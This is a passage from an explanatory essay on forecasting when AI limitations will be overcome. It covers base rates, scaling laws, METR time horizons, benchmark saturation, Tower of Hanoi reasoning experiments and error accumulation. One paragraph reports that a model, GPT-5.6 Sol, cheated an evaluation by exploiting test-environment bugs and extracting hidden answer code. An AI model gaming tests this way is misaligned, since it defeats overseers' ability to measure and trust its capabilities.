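These histories show that people can be right about an obstacle and wrong about every way around it. The eventual solution may also have been proposed long before it worked. Turing proposed in 1950 that machines be taught, and Bar-Hillel named learning as a route to automatic translation in 1953, but for decades the idea was only a proposed mechanism. Someone who backed it in 1953 would have chosen the right method but waited about sixty years for it to translate well.

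## Base rates and trends that need no known mechanism

Forecasters can predict when a limitation will be overcome without knowing how. They can look at how long similar obstacles have lasted, which gives a base rate, or plot how performance has changed and extend the line. Life insurers similarly predict how many customers will die next year without knowing what any of them will die of. But insurers have millions of similar cases, while AI forecasters have far fewer and disagree about which ones are similar.

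### Counting years of failure

The simplest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by assuming that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Each further failure lowers this a little, so the chance that the next k trials all fail is

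(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

and the chance of a first success somewhere among them is

k/(n + k + 1)

Suppose we want to estimate the chance that, within ten years, some machine will do a task that none can do now. Someone who starts counting at the Dartmouth workshop has seen 70 years of failure and gets 10/81, or about 12%. Someone who starts in late 2022, when ChatGPT made LLMs famous, has seen four years of failure and gets 10/15, or 67%. Both use the same rule and agree that no machine can do the task yet. Their estimates differ because they disagree about when the attempt began.

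The essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests counting from when the event became much more likely than before. This gives some support to starting in 2022, if LLMs are the first method with a real chance of doing the task. But the essay also shows why nobody should trust the 67%, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. Applied to the Gherkin, a London office tower completed in 2003, the rule would have given a 50% chance of collapse within a year. After the tower had stood for 19 years, it would still have given a 1 in 21 chance of collapse in the next year. The bias shrinks with more years of observation, so it is much worse after four years than after 70.

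The answer also depends on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) consider a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while one who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by making the trials infinitely short. If T years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next t years is then t/(T + t). This raises the 12% to 12.5% and the 67% to 71%. They warn that their formula, too, is a poor guide when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

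### A better starting guess, and other clocks

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair the rule for forecasts of AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability" drawn from comparable projects. If this probability is 1/m, and the forecaster learns from failures at the rate he preferred, the chance of success within k more trials is

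k/(m + n + k − 1)

Setting m to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table shows what happens to the ten-year forecast with other values.

| First-trial probability | After 70 years of failure | After 4 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 67% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.2% |

If a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/300, the starting date hardly matters, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from its absence. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence that it wouldn't be built by 2036. Anyone who gives AGI by 2036 a very low chance must have thought from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

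Davidson's central choice for AGI was 1/300. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and succeeded in building, which took a median of 75 years, then lowered his estimate because the list left out the failures. He also considered how often technology has transformed society, how many such transformations people could plausibly expect in one decade, and how long mathematicians take to settle well-known conjectures (the yearly chance is about 1 in 170). He thought all these arguments were fairly weak. A narrower limitation may call for a quite different comparison. A weakness that researchers first noticed in LLMs two years ago has more in common with other recent LLM weaknesses, many of which lasted only a few years, than with a society-changing technology like the steam engine.

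Davidson also changed what counts as a trial, because a year in which ten thousand people work on a problem is a bigger attempt than a year in which ten do. He tried counting each 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial and, separately, each 1% rise in the largest amount of computation used to develop a system. Every doubling then counts as about 70 trials. He used percentages because later discoveries usually need more effort than earlier ones. US research had grown by about 4.3% a year, but the number of AI papers had grown by 11.4%, so when measured by research effort, AI accumulated trials about two and a half times as fast as a typical field. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computation. After weighting the three measures equally and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on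 8%, though other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

Spending on computation has since outpaced Davidson's cautious scenario, in which the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. A forecaster who believes computation drives progress should therefore expect AGI sooner than the scenario implied, but one who thinks a new idea is needed has no such reason. Whether to use computation as the clock therefore depends on whether scaling is enough, which the formula can't settle.

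The start date is equally debatable. People have always wanted to automate their work, so one could start in 5000 BC, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson replied that a Bronze Age year was a much smaller attempt at AGI than a modern year, and weighting years by technological progress raises the figure to about 3%. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* wanted to count observers instead of years. If interest in the timing of AI grows until AI arrives, most people who ever ask about it will live shortly before it arrives, so we should expect that we do too. But just as many people would ask during a boom that ended in disappointment.

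Another commenter, on Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), called the framework useless because AI research had no clear first trial. The objection is partly right, since no one can say which year the first trial took place. But anybody who gives a date for AGI relies on some view of how hard it is to build, and Davidson at least wrote his down where others can change it. A more serious weakness, which he acknowledged, is that the framework ignores how good AI systems have become. The Epoch AI article advises against using the framework when we know what fraction of the work is complete, as the biologists sequencing the human genome did. Nobody knows that fraction for most of AI's limitations, but many of them have a record of scores.

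### What scaling laws predict

The most regular trend in AI is in how well language models predict text. Researchers measure this with the training loss, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the formula

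L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and other researchers have since argued for somewhat different values.

With the published constants, the predicted loss is about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. This forecast is precise and needs no theory of how the network works, but we cannot tell from it whether the larger model will be able to count the blocks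 in a pile.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted that more scaling would make this limitation worse.

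Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed the evidence more widely in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. The laws also leave out much of what developers now do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, such as refining a model for certain tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Sarma and colleagues are still right to count scaling laws among the better inputs to a forecast, provided the forecaster has separate evidence connecting the loss to the skill being forecast.

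### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some skills cannot be predicted from smaller models. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. If skills appear like this, a long record of failure is weak evidence that failure will continue, but forecasters can't use it to predict success either.

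Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score on a test that credits only perfect answers is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 60% to 80% to 95%, that score goes from 8% to 33% to 77%. With partial credit for each digit, the same models improve smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

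This explains many jumps, but they still matter, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is still the wrong number. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some jumps remain even when the scoring is continuous. On certain tasks, models performed no better than chance until their training loss fell below a threshold. Charlie Snell and colleagues found a way to predict some of these thresholds in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

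Someone who wants to know whether a limitation is about to be overcome should therefore look at partial credit as well as the final score. If models get more of each answer right with every generation, a final score of zero can rise quickly. If partial credit is flat too, there is less reason to expect change soon, though Du's results still leave some. A forecast that extends to only four times the computation doesn't reach far ahead, because developers have often increased computation by more than that between generations.

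### Time horizons

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures progress on a scale that people find easier to interpret than loss. It times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long a task takes a person and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of three hours does not mean that the model works for three hours or that anyone can rely on it for a three-hour job.

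Time horizons have grown very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Forecasters could expect the next increase without knowing which change in training would produce it.

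The growth rate depends on the year the trend is measured from. METR's January 2026 estimates put the doubling time at 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. From a 12-hour time horizon, these rates give about 44, 83 and 206 hours after a year, a range from roughly one working week to more than a month of full-time work. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argued that the recent pace would not last and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success on tasks. They could increase spending on it much faster than their total budget while it was a small part of that budget, but once it became a large part, it could grow only about as fast as the budget.

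METR had too few long tasks to show whether this was right. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the larger set as nearly saturated. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range that equals eleven months of progress at the fastest rate. The later estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

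Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how these attempts were treated, and trusted neither figure. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also warns that METR may skip some models, so the latest points on the trend line may be sparse as well as uncertain.

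METR has since turned to other measures. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR used that contest to define an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve equal improvements. People had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction cost them about $2,500. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

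These results are more modest than a 12-hour time horizon might suggest, perhaps because the models were trying to improve work that experts had already optimised 77 times. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were getting much better at skills relevant to AI research and that this was becoming harder to measure. A new measure may be better, but it will at first lack the years of data that made the old one useful for forecasting.

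### An index, and three benchmarks that fell quickly

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses results from many benchmarks to place AI systems on a single scale. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each system's capability, so harder benchmarks can extend the scale when one becomes too easy. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 update put the growth at 14 points a year, so the index showed no marked slowdown up to then.

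The units of this index are arbitrary, and its smoothness comes partly from averaging. A model can gain ten points by improving at mathematics and programming without getting any better at interpreting images. The index is good evidence that AI as a whole is still improving, but forecasting a particular limitation requires tests of that limitation.

Some of these tests have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about a year. In ARC-AGI-2, solvers work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, has interactive puzzles with no instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 has research-level mathematics problems.

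| Benchmark | Best score near release | Later score | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | The later system used far more computation per puzzle than an ordinary chatbot |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | The same model scored 99.9% in software with features its developer had designed |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | The first score is for 50 problems and the later one for a corrected set of 43 |

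GPT-6 Astra achieved the later scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" both. For comparing models over time, 62.7% is the better figure for ARC-AGI-3, because other companies' models ran in the same neutral software. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% as recently as July. Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all its tiers, so some of the early failures may have been correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong. Neither the choice of software nor the errors in FrontierMath come close to explaining the whole rise.

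Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, but a base rate drawn from such benchmarks may overstate how quickly other limitations will be overcome. Laplace's rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, so three successes out of three would mean an 80% chance that the next benchmark of this kind will saturate as fast. However, these three are famous partly because they saturated so fast. Developers also work hardest on well-known tests with answers that a computer can check, and many limitations are not well known and have no such answers.

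Success on a very difficult benchmark also doesn't guarantee success on an easy one. One model almost completed FrontierMath Tier 4, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same series, still failed some of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### The chip industry's red boxes

The semiconductor industry offers a rare test of this kind of forecasting because for years it published a list of obstacles it did not know how to overcome. The list was part of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which set out what chips would need in future years if progress continued. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 1999 edition coloured a box white if solutions existed, yellow if engineers were pursuing them and red if there were no known solutions. Two years later, the roadmap warned that most red areas were within five years. Engineers called the point where the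 red boxes began the "red brick wall".

Chipmakers eventually solved many of the red-brick problems. One was the insulating layer inside each transistor, which had become only about five atoms thick and leaked current. In 2007 Intel started making chips with a hafnium-based insulator that could be thicker and still do the same job. Another problem was printing finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet light eventually solved it, although chipmakers began using it in mass production only around 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had once hoped. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the final ITRS report, compared an older roadmap with the chips of 2016 and found that features had become smaller than the roadmap predicted. But the roadmap had also predicted silicon wafers up to 400 millimetres across, and factories were still using 300-millimetre ones.

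Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, did not keep to its earlier trend. The roadmap described in Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* projected that it would double every three years until 2010 and every five years after that, and included a projection of 20 gigahertz. Ordinary desktop processors reached nearly 4 gigahertz in 2004, and two decades later the fastest ran at about 6. The earlier trend had been excellent, but a forecaster who extended it would have been badly wrong.

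The reason was heat. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. For decades, engineers shrank transistors to about 0.7 times their previous width in each generation. Capacitance and voltage fell to 0.7 of their old values and frequency rose by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor used about half as much power. Twice as many fitted into the same area, and the heat from that area stayed the same. But transistors leak too much when the voltage gets very low, so in the early 2000s engineers could no longer keep reducing it. With V fixed, the same step doubles the heat. They kept shrinking transistors and largely gave up raising the frequency.

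Performance still grew. IRDS (2023), the successor to the ITRS, credits graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, with returning performance to its historical trend. Those chips later made modern neural networks practical. A forecaster would therefore have been right to predict "more computation" without saying how, but not to predict "faster clocks". This fits the argument, which Kurzweil made into a law, that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. But programs that had to do their steps one after another gained little from the change, so for their users the limitation lasted.

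In some ways, the comparison makes AI forecasts look better than they should. The red boxes described precise physical requirements, and Kahng also defines a red brick as something that needs billions of dollars of research. The roadmap helped the industry coordinate that spending, so it was partly a plan. Engineers also knew what a better insulator would have to do before they found one, whereas researchers often can't say exactly what a model that misreads a picture is missing. The solved bricks described here are also well-known cases, so we can't infer from them what share of all the red boxes engineers cleared on time.

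### When a trend bears on a limitation

A trend is good evidence about a limitation when the tests measure the failure itself on new cases, and scores have been rising but are still below the maximum. Scores for translation quality or success on unfamiliar puzzles can meet these conditions. A single set of results cannot show a trend. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, for example, measures visual perception directly, but it has only one round of scores, so forecasters cannot extrapolate from it until later models take the same test.

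The trend is much weaker evidence about an ability that the tests leave out. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while people at work often have to decide what needs doing and deal with changing goals. Each task also starts afresh, so a model that remembered nothing from one job to the next could double its time horizon every few months without getting any better at learning after deployment. Very long tasks might eventually require such learning, and a lack of it would then slow the trend, but models might also manage with workarounds such as keeping good notes.

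Even a well-chosen trend can continue only if its inputs keep growing. Suppose the most expensive training run costs $1 billion and that cost grows by a factor of 2.5 every year. After ten years it would be about $9.5 trillion, nearly a third of what the United States economy now produces in a year. Spending growth must slow well before then, and progress will slow with it unless developers find cheaper methods. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress by 2030, but equally plausible that progress will continue at its recent pace or accelerate because AI speeds up research. Which of these happens matters much less for a forecast one or two years ahead than for one ten years ahead.

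Base rates and trends work best together. The base rate gives the prior odds, and the trend gives a likelihood ratio for updating them. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of comparable weaknesses have disappeared within three years, so the odds that a given weakness will do so are 3 to 7. If steady gains on held-out cases are three times as likely for a weakness that will disappear in that time as for one that won't, seeing them raises the odds to 9 to 7, or 56%. If several generations of models show no gain even with partial credit, and that is three times as likely for a weakness that will last beyond three years, the odds fall to 1 to 7, or about 13%. A flat trend doesn't show why the models fail, so researchers still have to vary the task and see what makes the failure better or worse.

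## Experiments on what current models cannot do

An experimenter can keep the rules of a task fixed, make it longer or change one detail, and see where a model starts to fail. The result describes only the models tested, so a forecast based on it needs a reason to expect later models to fail in the same way. A dispute about an old puzzle shows how hard it can be to find such a reason.

### The Tower of Hanoi

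In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023, but choosing the next move is no harder with ten disks than with five.

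In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers had noticed a problem with published mathematics contests. Models scored lower on a 2025 American school contest than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had found the later contest easier. The models had perhaps seen the older problems in training. Puzzles also let the researchers control the difficulty.

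"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. It analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

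Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they started to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

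The models still failed at about the same number of disks when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle. If their only problem had been finding the solution, the algorithm should have let them solve puzzles with more disks. At least part of their difficulty was therefore in carrying out a long series of simple steps without a mistake.

### The replies

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the text and explains that he left it off the list of authors only because the preprint server's rules required it. He later described the paper, which had not been peer reviewed, as a joke that went viral. Other researchers have nevertheless cited it as evidence, so its arguments need an answer.

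The first version argued that the models had reached their limit of 64,000 tokens. It assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step, which would use up the limit at six or seven disks, almost exactly where the failures began. Readers pointed out that the models wrote the list only once. At ten tokens a move, a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit, and even 12 disks would fit. Lawsen corrected this error and another in the number of tokens per move. He then suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they can use, and cited an output in which a model left out the remaining moves to keep its answer short.

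Stopping early would explain why a model's list of moves is incomplete, but not why it contains an illegal move. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles typically came around move 40 or 50. They also switched off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed.

Lawsen's second argument was that models could solve much larger puzzles if they were allowed to write a program. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. He reported "very high accuracy" but gave no figures, and admitted that he had run too few trials for a firm result. A model could also pass this test by reproducing the standard program from memory, since it is a few lines long, appears in many textbooks and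 works for any number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that letting models use tools would reveal nothing about their reasoning, just as a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand learns nothing from answers produced by software. Whether to allow tools depends on the forecast. A forecast of whether AI will be able to produce long solutions should allow them, because users will have them, but tools would spoil a test of whether the model itself can follow a procedure reliably.

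Lawsen's third objection was correct. The original experiment included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted them as failures. In these puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-seat boat, this is impossible for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and replied that most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which needs only 11 moves.

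*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each puzzle ten times. In River Crossing, the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple's models had failed to handle with three pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the failure at three pairs was a limitation of particular models.

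The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Answer length should then no longer have been a problem, but Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, struggling from four disks onward and often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

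### How small errors add up

All-or-nothing scoring, which can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, can also make one seem to collapse. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The length H that it completes half the time is therefore

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The table applies the same assumptions to the Tower of Hanoi.

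| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | Above 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a model has a steady error rate per move, each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly squares its chance of success, because the number of moves doubles. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which would imply about 3% at nine disks, where Shojaee and colleagues reported that its accuracy collapsed. In this case, a small, steady error rate would have produced much the same graph as a barrier to reasoning.

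People have drawn opposite conclusions from the formula. LeCun used it in 2023 to argue that models which produce text one piece at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times longer, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. A forecaster who sees short-task scores levelling off near 100% could therefore badly underestimate how much performance on longer tasks is about to improve.

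The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Sinha and colleagues tested with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model had to look up a word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which would not happen if errors were independent.

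To find out why, the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors its history contained, the more new ones it made. They call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in keeping with what came before. Larger models coped better with a long history, but mistakes in that history still made them less accurate. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A forecaster looking only at model size would have expected this failure to last, but a different kind of training had already removed it.

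Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could do at most six when it had to answer directly. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step. The comparison with the Tower of Hanoi is loose, because numbers can be added in any order, while each move in the puzzle depends on the one before.

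Self-conditioning cannot fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, since reasoning models had those too. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another cause. To produce each token, a model uses an operation called attention to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors in these weights build up over a long text until one of them tips the output to a wrong token. In its simplest case, where errors can go in two independent directions, their formula reduces to

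a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where a is the chance that the whole answer is right, c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. If a model succeeds half the time at length 100, this predicts 94% success at length 50 and 16% at length 200. With independent errors the figures would be 71% and 25%, so accumulating noise produces a steeper collapse.

They tested the general formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks at random so that memorised solutions wouldn't help, and gave the models a simple algorithm. Accuracy still fell as the problems got longer, roughly as the formula predicted. The formula completely failed to predict Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition, but it worked once they told the model to use a single method, perhaps because the model had been using different methods for numbers of different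 lengths.

A different assumption about how the noise accumulates fitted about as well, so the good fit does not prove the proposed cause. Testing a remedy gave better evidence. If the model is giving weight to the wrong digits, labelling each digit should help. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that every digit came with its own power of x, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

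### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Each call gave the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. The next step started with a new call, so no call included a long history.

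MAKER asks for several answers to each step and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, the chance of completing a million steps with one answer per step is practically zero. It rises to about 35% if the winning answer needs a lead of two votes, and to 99.9% with a lead of three, which MAKER used. MAKER also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

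MAKER worked around the limitation that Shojaee and colleagues had found, but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 mini itself did not change. People gave it the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and ordinary software passed each position to the next call. But a workaround may be enough for a user. Memory chips and communication lines also make errors, and engineers have made computers reliable by correcting those errors instead of waiting for perfect components. A forecast that LLMs on their own will fail at long procedures can therefore be right even if systems built from LLMs succeed at them.

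The method works only if errors are scattered and fairly rare. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested single steps and voting on another of Apple's puzzles, in which equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap ends on a row of squares. The models were again given the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, even though 13 a side takes only 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 a side, none with 15 and 96% with 16.

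This odd pattern arose because a few positions caused nearly all the errors. The model dropped or added a checker when it copied a long row of identical ones. At some positions it was wrong more than half the time, so requiring a larger lead in votes made the right answer less likely to win. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, but only 2% with a lead of ten. This problem would not have been visible in the average accuracy per step, because the model got most of the other steps right almost every time.

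Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the model predict eight moves at a time from neighbouring positions and vote among the overlapping predictions. With this method o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17. GPT-5.2 used more than 43 million tokens for a solution of 323 moves. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the mistakes, but they have not tested this. So far, voting has been shown to correct scattered errors in a task that people have already divided into steps, but not in long tasks in general.

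### Facts learned in one direction

Another kind of failure has a better-understood cause. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When they asked the model who composed it, the model was no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Web pages probably mention famous people's parents mostly in articles about the famous people. That might explain the celebrity result, but it can't explain why GPT-3 failed on invented facts.

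Models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt, so the weakness is in how they store what they learn in training. Because a model learns to predict what comes next, training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A but does little to make A more likely after B.

If this explanation is right, training in both directions should help, and it does. Olga Golovneva and colleagues largely overcame the problem in their tests by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Shen Nie and colleagues built a model that learns to fill in missing words in any order. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), they reported that, when given a line of a poem, it was better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before, though worse at supplying the line after.

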